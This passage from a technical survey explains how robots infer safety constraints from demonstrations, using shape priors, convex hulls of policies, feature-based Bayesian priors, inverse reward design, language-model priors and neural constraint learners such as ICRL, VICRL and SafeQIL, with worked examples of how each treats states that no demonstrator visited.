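Suppose the forbidden spots at (2, 1) and (5, 3) are two small, separate spills. A learner that assumes a single box will label the whole rectangle between them, 6 square metres, as guaranteed unsafe, although most of it is dry. The error would be more dangerous in the corridor if there were an open hatch at position 9, because the robot would be certain that the hatch was ordinary floor, however many couriers there were at the side door.

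Allowing extra boxes avoids these errors but weakens the guarantees. With two intervals in the corridor, position 9 would no longer be guaranteed safe. A learner can find the minimum number of boxes by starting with one and adding more until some arrangement fits the demonstrations. But the demonstrations can't rule out a larger number, because there could always be another obstacle that no demonstrator came near.

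The 2019 paper tested this procedure on a U-shaped region, which takes three boxes to describe. After the second demonstration, two boxes were enough to fit the data, and the learner labelled some allowed space as guaranteed unsafe. The third demonstration forced it to add a third box, which removed the errors but left the guaranteed regions covering less of the space. In a second test, the obstacle was a diagonal bar, which no finite number of aligned boxes can match exactly. The minimum number of boxes needed to fit the data rose from three after one demonstration to six after three demonstrations.

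If these procedures use the fewest boxes that fit the data, each recovered box must overlap the true forbidden region, because the learner could drop any box that didn't and still explain the data. The learner may therefore overestimate an obstacle's size, but it won't infer one far from any real hazard.

A learner discovers that it has assumed the wrong shape only if the data contradict that shape. In a test by Chou, Ozay and Berenson, two demonstrations had partly revealed a shelf, which the learner modelled as one box. It discovered the error only because the arm hit a second object on the lower part of the rack while carrying out its plan. No single box was consistent with the demonstrations, the collision and the free space the arm had crossed, so the learner switched to two boxes and computed a new belief before replanning.

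Tolerance for imperfect demonstrators can hide the contradiction. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, minimise the total departure from one of the KKT conditions instead of requiring an exact fit. The learner can then return a best-fitting region even when the family contains no exact explanation. The remaining error may be large, but it is hard to tell whether it comes from the shape, the learned dynamics or the demonstrator.

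A modeller can avoid ruling out unexpected hazards by giving some probability to a richer family of forbidden regions. Suppose the robot in the corridor assigns a 10% chance to a second hazard, one metre long and equally likely to start anywhere from 8 to 11 metres. Position 9 then has a 3.3% chance of being forbidden, instead of zero. This is low enough for the robot to use the corridor in most circumstances, but a sensor reading could still raise the probability enough to change that decision.

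Methods that don't fix the forbidden region's shape in advance sometimes still require guesses about it. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* uses a Gaussian process, but the best place to request a new demonstration depends on whether the nearby boundary bulges outwards or curves inwards. Since this is unknown, the method generates one pair of start and goal positions for each case.

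### Convex sets of policies

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a shape that doesn't depend on knowing what obstacles look like. Its algorithm, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), works with demonstrators who have different, unknown rewards. A detour is therefore not evidence of a constraint, since the demonstrator may have preferred the longer route. CoCoRL uses only the fact that the demonstrated behaviour was allowed.

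Each constraint in CoCoRL limits the expected total cost of a policy, where the cost is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. A rule against ever entering a state limits the expected number of visits to that state to zero. If two policies satisfy every constraint, so does any policy whose expected features are a weighted average of theirs, because its expected costs are the same weighted average. The set of safe policies is therefore convex, and CoCoRL takes the convex hull of the demonstrated policies, the smallest convex set that contains them all.

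Suppose the features are the average minutes per trip spent in a library and in a hospital ward. Three couriers have averages of (4, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), so the hull is a triangle with these corners. A policy with averages of (2, 1) lies on its edge and is guaranteed safe. A policy with averages of (3, 1) lies outside and may be acceptable, but the true rule could be that library minutes plus twice the ward minutes must not exceed 4. All three couriers obey that rule, and this policy breaks it with a total of 5.

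Lindner and colleagues prove this in general. For any policy outside the hull, there are constraints and rewards under which every demonstrator behaved optimally and that policy is unsafe, so no method could guarantee safety for a larger set without further assumptions. CoCoRL keeps the planner inside the hull and assigns no probabilities to policies outside it.

The convexity concerns the expected features of policies, not physical space. Suppose one courier always passes a pillar on the left and another always passes it on the right. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between their routes has an average position inside the pillar but never hits the pillar. If one feature counts the time spent inside the pillar, both couriers score zero on it, and so does every policy in the hull. If left-right position were the only feature, walking straight into the pillar would have the same expected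 features as tossing the coin. The guarantee would then fail because the cost of hitting the pillar is not a weighted sum of the features.

The features also determine how CoCoRL treats states that no demonstrator visited. If each state has its own feature that counts visits, no policy in the hull ever enters an unvisited state, so the east storeroom and every other unvisited room are off limits. With broader features, such as speed and distance from other people, the robot can enter new rooms as long as its expected feature totals stay inside the hull.

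CoCoRL's safety guarantee requires the demonstrations to be safe, but they need not be optimal. Optimality affects how quickly the hull grows. If both the rewards and the costs are weighted sums of the features, a demonstrator who maximises reward ends up at a corner of the true safe set. Once the demonstrations include every corner that matters for the rewards in use, the robot loses no reward by staying inside the hull. The learner estimates each policy's expected features from a limited number of trips, so the guarantee allows the budgets to be exceeded slightly. Halving that excess takes about four times as many trips.

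In tests on 10 × 10 grids, CoCoRL's policies stayed within the budgets even when the goals changed or the agent's moves became deterministic. Reusing the demonstrators' policies broke the budgets when moves became deterministic, because the same policies then led to different state visits. In a driving simulation of a four-way intersection, CoCoRL was again consistently safe but needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When the hull was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car fell back on a default controller that kept it stopped before the intersection.

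## Feature-based priors: states with the same features share a rule

Gaussian processes and shape priors link states by their position, but many rules depend on other features. A warehouse might ban robots from red floor, or from driving above a certain speed. A feature-based prior gives each such rule a probability, so evidence about one red cell changes the belief about every other red cell, however distant.

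Scobee and Sastry treat bans on single cells as feature rules too, by adding one feature for each state and one for each action. For example, only cell 47 has the feature "being cell 47". A red cell can then be off limits because of a rule against red floor, a ban on that cell alone, or both.

### From three red cells to a fourth

Suppose the rule "red is forbidden" has a prior probability of 0.05, and each cell also has a 0.05 chance of a separate ban. The robot then learns from signs that three red cells are forbidden. If the rule holds, all three had to be. If it doesn't, three separate bans have coincided, which had a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125. The posterior probability of the rule is

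0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.000125) = 0.998

A fourth red cell, which no courier ever approached, is forbidden with almost exactly the same probability.

| Red cells known to be forbidden | Belief in the rule | Belief that another red cell is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The same calculation applies to the two storerooms in the office building, which were too far apart for a Gaussian process to link. With "storeroom" as the feature, learning that the west storeroom is forbidden raises the probability that the east one is also forbidden from 10% to 54%.

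A shared rule also lets us combine evidence that is too weak to matter for any single cell. Suppose 30 red cells each lie on a different route, and 1% of couriers would take each of those routes if it were open. We observe 20 couriers, and none of them steps on a red cell. If the prior contains only separate bans, each red cell's probability of being forbidden rises from 5% to about 6%. If the prior instead contains a rule that forbids all red cells, the rule's visit probability is 0.3, because 30% of couriers would cross some red cell if all of them were open. The rule's probability then rises from 5% to 98%.

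If a single courier walks over a red cell, a strict rule against red floor must be false. The probability that the next red cell is forbidden then drops to 5%, even if three others are known to be forbidden. Since real rules often have exceptions, a modeller might instead assume that the rule forbids each red cell with probability 0.9. With three red cells known to be forbidden and one visited, the probability of the rule is then 97%, and the probability that the next red cell is forbidden is 87%.

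### Features that always occur together

Now suppose all three forbidden red cells are also on a slope, and a strict rule "slopes are forbidden" also has a prior of 0.05. Either rule explains all three cells. The belief in the red rule falls from 0.998 to 0.51, and the belief that a flat red cell is forbidden falls to 0.54, which is slightly higher because the cell could also be banned separately. More red, sloping cells wouldn't help distinguish the rules, because both rules predict every one of them, so the rules' relative probability depends only on their priors.

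| Prior for "red is forbidden" | Prior for "slopes are forbidden" | Belief that a flat red cell is forbidden | Belief that a grey sloping cell is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.05 |

The bottom row describes a designer who never thought of slopes. Leaving slope off the feature list gives the slope rule a prior of zero, so the robot becomes almost certain that flat red floor is forbidden. It also treats a grey slope like flat grey floor. A robot whose designer listed both features is justifiably less confident about flat red floor and grey slopes.

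Evidence about one flat red cell would largely settle which rule is true. If a courier walks over the cell, the red rule is false and the belief in the slope rule rises to 0.998. If the robot instead finds a "no entry" sign on it, the belief in the red rule rises to 0.95. The true rule might also be narrower and forbid only floor that is both red and sloping. Giving this rule a prior of 0.05 as well would lower the initial belief that a flat red cell is forbidden to 0.38.

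### Features missing from the demonstrations

Suppose the east wing has some blue floor and the west wing has none. The rule "blue is forbidden" has a visit probability of zero on the recorded trips, so it keeps its prior of 0.05. Including the chance that a cell is banned separately, each blue cell has about a 10% probability of being forbidden.

The robot can remain uncertain whether blue floor is allowed only if blue is on the designer's list of features. Suppose the list contains only floor colours, the prior allows no separate bans on individual states, and the couriers have walked over plenty of grey floor. The robot will then be certain that a chemical store with a grey floor is allowed, because no feature on the list distinguishes it from a grey-floored corridor.

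*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is an early statement of this problem, for rewards instead of constraints. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to encounter grass and dirt paths. The function encourages the robot to reach its target quickly and stay off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered, and if it takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

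Their method treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she probably chose a function that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If w is a list of true weights, one per feature, then

P(w | Alice's function) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here φ contains the average feature totals, such as steps on grass, that Alice's function produces in the training environment. The parameter β describes how good she is at writing reward functions, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the functions she could have written. One of the paper's approximations makes the calculation the same as learning from β demonstrations with those feature totals.

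In a training environment without lava, the lava total is zero for every function that Alice could have written. The lava weight is therefore always multiplied by zero and does not affect the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a grid they called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. One robot maximised Alice's reward function literally. Another sampled weights from the posterior and chose the route with the highest worst-case reward. The second robot entered lava less often.

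In another version of the test, two sensors identified the terrain, and their readings always agreed in training. At test time, one sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. Alice's function could have relied on either sensor and produced the same training behaviour, so the posterior did not determine which sensor mattered. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified correctly.

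In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature and instead received 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because reward functions that penalised its unfamiliar readings fit the training behaviour as well as Alice's own. The robot can therefore be uncertain about terrain the designer never named, if the raw measurements differ from those of familiar terrain. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, which forced lava into one of those categories.

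Cautious planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They don't expect the method to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the features were the red, green and blue values of the terrain's colour, for instance, a weighted sum of them would probably not represent what Alice wants.

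*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) shows that a feature can be present in training and still go untested. In its example, Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her shopping agent first picks a $6 overnight flight with a stopover. She adds a penalty for stopovers, the agent switches to a $7 nonstop flight, and she doesn't notice that the agent has no penalty for flying overnight. Under the paper's method, she would choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers, one that picks the $6 flight and one that picks an $8 daytime flight. Her choice of the daytime flight would show that she dislikes flying overnight.

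Later versions try to alert the designer to missing features. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes environments in which the current reward function might fail, and the designer can add new features in response. But He and Dragan note that this works best when the possible proposals cover everything the robot will meet after deployment. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, instead collects the environments the robot encounters in use, including those with new features, and asks a person about them in batches.

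### An indicator and a weight for each feature

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, apply feature-based inference to constraints. Their algorithm, Preference-Based Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (PBICRL), gives each feature a yes-or-no indicator c and a penalty weight w. The indicator records whether the feature is constrained, and the weight records how serious a violation is. A state's reward is the sum over all features of

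(nominal weight + c × w) × feature value

The data are trajectories that a person has sorted into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. Some of them break the constraints, so the learner sees examples of forbidden behaviour as well as allowed behaviour. For each pair of trajectories from different groups, the algorithm calculates the probability that the better one would win a comparison:

e^(βA − m) / (e^(βA − m) + e^(βB))

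A and B are the average rewards per step of the better and worse trajectories. The margin m is larger for groups that should be further apart. A positive margin lowers the probability unless A is clearly larger than B, which pushes the learner towards weights that separate the groups.

PBICRL explores possible constraints by repeatedly picking a feature at random and either flipping its indicator or adding a small random number to its weight. It keeps the change if the likelihood does not fall. Otherwise, it keeps the change with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one. This is a standard way to sample from a posterior, except that the rule omits the prior, which amounts to using a uniform prior over the indicators and over weights of any size.

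If a feature appears in none of the ranked trajectories, changing its indicator or weight doesn't affect the likelihood, so the sampler accepts every such change. The indicator is 1 in about half the samples, and the weight follows a random walk that never converges. With a step size of 0.1, which Papadimitriou and Brown used in two of their tests, the weight typically moves about 10 units from its starting point in 10,000 steps. It can also become positive, which would reward the robot for entering states with that feature.

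The full set of samples would make this obvious, because the missing feature's indicator and weight would keep changing. But PBICRL returns only the MAP estimate, which contains whatever values the missing feature had when the likelihood of the other features peaked. The result might be "constrained, weight −7" in one run and "not constrained" in the next, and either would look the same as a result based on strong evidence. The printed algorithm returns its last sample instead of the best one, but the missing feature's values would be just as arbitrary.

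Including a prior in the acceptance rule would correct the problem with the indicator. With a prior of 0.05, the sampler would accept a proposal to switch on a missing feature's indicator only one time in 19, and the indicator would be 1 in 5% of the samples. The weight would also need a prior to keep it from drifting.

Every constraint in the tests appeared in the data. In one test, a point moved across a flat area to a goal in the top right corner, past an orange region and a red one. The four features, with their true weights, were closeness to the goal (1), being in the orange region (−10), being in the red region (−100) and not having arrived yet (−1). PBICRL was given the weights for closeness and for not having arrived, along with 60 trajectories in each of three groups, which provided 10,800 comparisons.

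Averaged over five runs, PBICRL correctly identified both constraints and estimated weights close to the true ones. Bayesian preference learning, a similar method without indicators, wrongly penalized the two unconstrained features. PBICRL initially underestimated how bad the red region was. The estimate improved significantly after Papadimitriou and Brown adjusted the margins to reflect that the gap between bad and very bad trajectories was about four times the gap between good and bad ones.

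PBICRL can also learn where a threshold lies, which a rule like "above speed v" requires. In another test, a simulated running robot received a penalty for going past position 8. With 100 good and 100 bad trajectories, the mean squared error of the inferred position was 0.07. With 20 of each, it was 50.7, with a standard deviation of 98.7 across the five runs. This spread suggests that one run missed the threshold completely and the others came close.

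### Rules that apply to part of a task

Some constraints hold only during one stage of a task. A robot arm that slides a clamp along a pipe has to keep the clamp aligned with the pipe, but it can hold the clamp at any angle on the way there. A learner that looked only for rules that hold throughout the demonstration would discard the alignment rule, because the arm breaks it on the way to the pipe.

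*Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2019) divides a single demonstration into parts, each with its own subgoal and constraints. Within a part, a constraint keeps a feature within a fixed distance of its average value. For example, if the clamp's angle to the pipe stays near zero while it slides, the learner can require the angle to stay near zero until the arm reaches the next subgoal.

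The division into parts has a Dirichlet process prior, which doesn't fix the number of parts in advance. Each step of the demonstration joins an existing part with probability proportional to the number of steps already in it, or starts a new part with probability proportional to a parameter η. With 99 steps already assigned, the prior chance that the next step starts a new part is 9% for η = 10 and 0.001% for η = 0.001.

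The prior on constraints is much more rigid. To keep the calculation manageable, the method constrains either all the features that stay consistent within a part or none of them, so it can't tell a feature that mattered from one that stayed constant by accident. If height were a feature and the demonstrator happened to hold the clamp at the same height throughout, the learner would treat that height as a requirement too.

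Park and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing features that describe the clamp's position relative to the pipe, such as its distance from the centre line. These features also let the constraints apply to pipes of other shapes. After one demonstration on a straight pipe, they tested the method from 100 random starting positions on each of four pipes. The results varied with the value of η.

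| Method | Straight | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals and constraints | 100 | 100 | 97–98 | 95–98 |
| Subgoals only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward learned by maximum entropy | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| Reward designed by hand | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |

The demonstration contained no curved pipe, so the robot's success on curved pipe depended on the assumption that the same relative position must hold around a bend. Park and colleagues chose features for which this assumption was true.

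### Priors from language models

Language models can be used to write longer lists of features and set a prior for each one, since their training text describes many hazards that a designer might forget. In the example of the red and sloping cells, if a language model gave "red is forbidden" a prior of 0.20 and "slopes are forbidden" a prior of 0.01, the robot would be 96% sure that flat red floor is forbidden, without any new demonstrations.

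*Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* describes a system of this kind for robots that move objects around a table. A language model listed 338 kinds of object and rated about 60,000 pairs from 1 (unsafe together) to 5 (safe). These ratings supply the prior. The likelihood comes from seven short videos of a person moving objects, and describes how far apart people keep the objects. The system multiplies the prior by the likelihood to score how safe it is to bring one object within a given distance of another.

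If the prior gives a pair zero probability of being safe, no amount of safe human behaviour can raise that probability, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. The system therefore weakens the prior as the objects move apart. A safety probability of zero becomes 0.05 at a distance of 10 cm and 0.39 at 1 metre.

In 16 experiments with a robot arm, 14 people rated how safe its movements looked. The system received the top rating in 134 of 224 cases. A person steering the arm received it in 62, and two learned policies trained on about 30 human demonstrations received it in 13 and 14. The system also used a different motion planner from the learned policies, so the comparison does not show how much the language model's prior contributed.

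*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a language model to decide which features matter when learning a reward. A robot carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. Given the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", the language model marks the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop as relevant. Training then penalises the reward function if changes to the other numbers affect its output. This reduced the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of up to 4.7, compared with a method that used the instruction without marking features.

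With clear instructions, the language model found all the relevant numbers, but 21% of those it marked were irrelevant. It missed about 12% of the relevant ones when the instructions were vague and it first had to clarify them. Deleting the unmarked numbers worked poorly when the language model chose which to mark, especially with more demonstrations. A wrongly deleted feature has, in effect, a prior of zero, so further demonstrations can't restore it. Penalizing unmarked numbers instead was more robust because demonstrations could still override the penalty.

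Other systems take the constraints themselves from a model. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes a robot that sends camera images to a vision-language model, which outputs rules such as "on the floor" or "near the desk". A perception system then identifies the areas each rule covers. This step uses no demonstrations, so the robot's beliefs about a new room come from the model's training and the camera images.

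*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) keeps an explicit list of constraints, and a small model selects the ones that apply to the current task and scene. Because a fixed list can't cover every situation, a separate inspector model identifies missing constraints and adds them. The list then depends less on what the designer remembered, but it still won't cover a hazard that the inspector also misses.

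A language model's priors can also change when the request is repeated, as *LLM-BI* (2025) reports for the priors of a simple statistical model. With 100 data points, the language model's priors and a handwritten set led to almost identical posteriors, but a state without evidence has no data to reduce the difference. If the language model gave "storerooms are forbidden" a prior of 5% on Monday and 20% on Tuesday, the robot's belief that an unrecorded storeroom is forbidden would change by the same amount, ignoring any separate ban.

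*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs within a conversation. A designer can instead ask the model only for the prior probabilities and do the updating in ordinary code, which applies the rule exactly.

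## The defaults built into neural-network constraint learners

A modeller who writes down a prior can work out what it implies about the east storeroom. Neural-network constraint learners usually have no stated prior, but they still give the storeroom a score, because a network produces an output for any input. If the training data include nothing about a state, its score depends on the network's random starting weights, its architecture and any extra terms in the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

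### The training loop

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turned Scobee and Sastry's search into a training loop. A network gives each state-action pair a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed), and a trajectory's score is the product of the scores of its steps. The network starts with random weights, and the loop then alternates between two steps:

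1. Train a policy to earn as much nominal reward as possible while avoiding trajectories with low scores.
2. Adjust the network to raise the scores of the expert's trajectories and lower those of the policy's trajectories.

Suppose each state had its own adjustable score. The gradient with respect to the logarithm of that score would be the experts' average number of visits to the state minus the policy's expected number. If no expert visited the state, the gradient is the negative of the policy's expected number of visits, and that number plays the same role as the visit probability in the odds formula. If the policy never visits the state either, the gradient is zero and the score keeps its random starting value.

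A real network uses the same weights for every state, so training on the atrium also changes the storeroom's score. How far evidence spreads depends on the architecture and the course of training, and modellers rarely choose it as deliberately as they would choose a GP's kernel.

The loop also corrects scores that start too high more easily than scores that start too low. If the storeroom starts with a high score and offers a profitable shortcut, the policy will use it, and the score will fall unless experts use it too. The policy stays out if the starting score is low, and then only an expert's visit would directly raise it.

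Multiplying the scores makes the policy more cautious about long unfamiliar routes. If ten steps each have a score of 0.5, the trajectory's score is about 0.001, the same as for a ten-state corridor under the uniform prior. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* criticises this rule because a single unfamiliar step can make a whole trajectory look unsafe. It also warns of the opposite error, where an agent enters states with scores near 0.5 because it expects a high reward there.

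### A penalty for forbidding trajectories

To discourage unnecessary constraints, Anwar and colleagues add a regulariser, an extra term that favours some solutions over others. For a trajectory τ with score ζ(τ), it is

−δ × the sum of |1 − ζ(τ)| over the expert's and the policy's trajectories

Training maximises this term together with the likelihood, so it favours scores close to 1. The weight δ was 0.5 or 0.6 in their experiments.

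The regulariser resembles a sparsity prior, but it penalises only trajectories in the data, whereas a sparsity prior penalises every forbidden state on the map. The penalty for each trajectory is at most δ, whether the trajectory contains one forbidden state or ten. A state that neither the expert nor the policy visits adds nothing to the sum, so its label is undetermined, although the shared weights may push it towards "allowed".

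Even where it applies, the regulariser is weak. Suppose the loss averages both terms over trajectories, and the policy takes a route that no expert took. The likelihood pushes the logarithm of the route's score down with strength 1, and the regulariser pushes it up with strength δ × ζ(τ). With δ = 0.5 and a score of 0.9, the upward push is 0.45, and it shrinks as the score falls, so the regulariser only slows the fall. Under a sparsity prior with ρ = 0.05, by contrast, the MAP estimate forbids a state only if doing so raises the log-likelihood by more than 2.94.

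An experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows how much methods can differ in the labels they give to states away from the demonstrations. They trained their method on demonstrations from a simulated four-legged robot that was not allowed to move back past a certain line. They compared it with a plain classifier and with a method adapted from adversarial imitation learning, which trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's. The adversarial method did as well as theirs on the original task.

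They then gave the learned constraints to two new robots, one that moved in a circle and one with two of its four legs disabled. With constraints from Anwar and colleagues' method, both robots matched an expert's reward. With constraints from either of the other methods, the robots never crossed the line, but they earned less than a robot that ignored the constraint, which suggests these methods forbade too much. The adversarial method's errors had not mattered on the original task. Anwar and colleagues didn't test their method without the regulariser, so the comparison can't show whether the regulariser made the difference.

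In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) compared recovered constraint sets with the true ones on four 7 × 7 grids. Most of the methods they tested, including Anwar and colleagues', learned policies that matched the expert's well, but the constraint sets they recovered differed greatly and were usually too large. Liu and colleagues concluded that regularisation had only a limited effect.

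### A prior that applies only to the data

Liu and colleagues' own method, Variational Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (VICRL), has an explicit prior. For each state-action pair, its network outputs two positive numbers, α and β, which define a Beta distribution over the score, ranging from 0 to 1 with mean α/(α + β). The loss penalises the KL divergence between this distribution and a fixed Beta prior.

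In an exact Bayesian calculation with an independent prior, a state without evidence would keep this Beta distribution. To make training easier, however, VICRL sums the divergence only over the state-action pairs in its data. The prior therefore acts directly only on states in the data, although it would matter most for the others. The belief about an unseen state is again undetermined, and the prior influences it at most indirectly.

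The benchmark paper does not give the prior's parameters. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* lists nine tested configurations of VICRL, which use four different priors. All four have a mean score of 0.9, so they favour "allowed", but they represent different beliefs. The table shows three of these priors.

| Prior | Mean score | Chance that the score is below 0.5 | Value that the score exceeds with 95% probability |
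|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.9 | 0.2% | 0.72 |
| Beta(0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 8% | 0.35 |
| Beta(0.009, 0.001) | 0.9 | 10% | Almost 0 |

Under the prior in the top row, almost every state is mostly allowed. The prior in the bottom row is close to a Bernoulli prior with ρ = 0.1, under which a state is either fully allowed or fully forbidden. The best-performing configuration used Beta(9, 1), but it also differed from most others in learning rates, network size and training length. Two of the nine configurations differ only in the prior, but the paper doesn't report separate results for them.

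In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, VICRL's policies usually broke the true constraint less often than those of Anwar and colleagues' method. The violation rate fell from 40% to 0% for a simulated running robot, from 73% to 39% for a pendulum and from 41% to 31% for keeping a safe distance on a motorway. For a four-legged robot, it rose from 0% to 2%. VICRL also makes its policy more cautious by requiring it to satisfy every constraint sampled from the Beta distributions, so the prior may not explain the improvement.

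These tests also provide little information about states without evidence. Liu and colleagues chose constraints that an agent unaware of them would often break, so the forbidden regions, unlike the east storeroom, had a high visit probability.

### Lower values for undemonstrated states

Safe Q Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (SafeQIL), the 2026 method described earlier, lowers Q-values in undemonstrated states without trying to recover the constraints. It identifies undemonstrated states by training a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a state came from the demonstrations rather than the agent's own exploration.

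In a state that looks undemonstrated, SafeQIL replaces most of the task reward with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the discriminator's score. A score of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a score of 0.01 gives 4.6. SafeQIL also looks up a similar demonstrated state and penalises the agent's Q-value if it exceeds the value estimated from that demonstration.

The paper proves that if the safety assessment is a strict yes or no, actions outside the demonstrations never have higher Q-values than comparable demonstrated ones. The guarantee does not cover the actual discriminator, which outputs probabilities. A state that the agent has explored but no demonstrator visited is therefore unattractive but not forbidden. If the agent has not explored the state either, SafeQIL has no sample on which to apply the penalty or the limit, so the state's value is undetermined.

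SafeQIL was tested on four simulated tasks with 40 human demonstrations each. The table lists the average safety cost, which measures violations, followed by the average reward. The human demonstrators had a cost of zero on every task.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | Anwar and colleagues' method | No learned constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 34 / 5.3 | 63 / 21.9 | 63 / 23.2 | 49 / 27.5 |
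| Circle within boundaries | 29 / 27.1 | 5 / 26.3 | 178 / 28.4 | 392 / 58.8 |
| Press buttons | 70 / −3.8 | 35 / −14.1 | 222 / 0.3 | 299 / 19.5 |
| Push an object | 57 / −0.6 | 56 / −9.1 | 203 / 0.0 | 245 / 1.5 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than the unconstrained agent on every task, but it earned much less reward, and its average reward was negative on the last two tasks. VICRL was safer on three of the four tasks, but on the goal task it did worse than the unconstrained agent.

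The paper also reports results on the goal task with parts of SafeQIL removed one at a time. Without the penalty for undemonstrated states, the cost rose from 34 to 45. Without the limit on Q-values, the average cost fell to 29, but the standard deviation across three training runs rose from 3 to 14. The penalty thus seems to have reduced violations more than the limit did, while the limit mainly made the results more consistent.

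More demonstrations did not reliably help. With eight times as many, SafeQIL's cost on the goal task was 44. The paper suggests that the human demonstrator's strategy drifted between recording sessions, leaving conflicting examples for similar states.

According to the paper, SafeQIL's most important setting was the weight of a term that controls how steeply the discriminator's score changes between demonstrated and explored states. This weight plays a role similar to a GP's length scale. The best weight varied from task to task and was chosen by comparing reward with the true safety cost. In a real application, the constraints are unknown, so a designer couldn't measure that cost and would have to choose the weight another way.

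### Why a high score can mean little

If a discriminator is trained perfectly on equal numbers of demonstrated and explored states, its score for each state is the share of visits to that state that came from demonstrations. Nine visits out of ten and 900 out of 1,000 both give 0.9, so the score doesn't show how much evidence there is. If a state has no visits, the share is zero divided by zero, and the network extrapolates a score.

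The architecture can make this number extreme. Suppose couriers walk 1 metre to one side of a line and the policy walks 1 metre to the other side. A simple classifier puts the boundary on the line, and its raw output, before conversion to a score, changes by 2 per metre. The table compares this classifier with a network that has one tanh unit, whose output levels off, and with a zero-mean GP with a length scale of 1 metre that has observed g = −1 at the couriers' position.

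| Position on the couriers' side | Simple classifier | Tanh network | GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre from the line, visited | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 3 metres, unvisited | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 10 metres, unvisited | 0.999999998 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Both networks give unvisited floor a higher score than the floor the couriers used. On the other side of the line, they would classify unvisited floor as forbidden with equal confidence. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, tend to behave like the simple classifier. They are piecewise linear, so far enough along any straight line the raw output has a constant slope, and unless that slope is zero, the score approaches 0 or 1.

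Anwar and colleagues used tanh units in their constraint network, but their method was run with ReLU units in the later comparison with SafeQIL. The two versions could classify distant states differently even if they had learned the same labels near the demonstrations. A network can also extrapolate by labeling unsafe states as safe. In the GP tests, the neural baseline wrongly marked more than half of the cup task's test area as safe.

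Training the same network from several random starting points can reveal some of these guesses, because the copies may disagree about unvisited states. If they agree, the reason may be their shared architecture rather than evidence from the demonstrations.

### Asking for a confidence level

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a method meant to make the score reflect the amount of data. Its network compares a trajectory with each demonstration and outputs fractional counts of evidence that the trajectory is allowed or forbidden. These counts determine a Beta distribution over the share of people who would judge the trajectory safe. The user chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and the method uses the value that this share exceeds with that probability.

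If the counts work as intended, a trajectory with no evidence has a uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1). Each count in favour adds one to the first parameter. The table shows the resulting scores with no unfavourable evidence.

| Evidence that the trajectory is allowed | Score at 30% confidence | Score at 70% confidence | Score at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
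| 20 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The method can thus distinguish a well-supported trajectory from a poorly supported one, which the mean alone may not do. With no evidence, the score is one minus the confidence level, so an unfamiliar trajectory looks fairly safe at 30% confidence (a score of 0.7) and almost forbidden at 90% (0.1). The user therefore sets the default by choosing the confidence level, much as the choice of margin set it for the GP.

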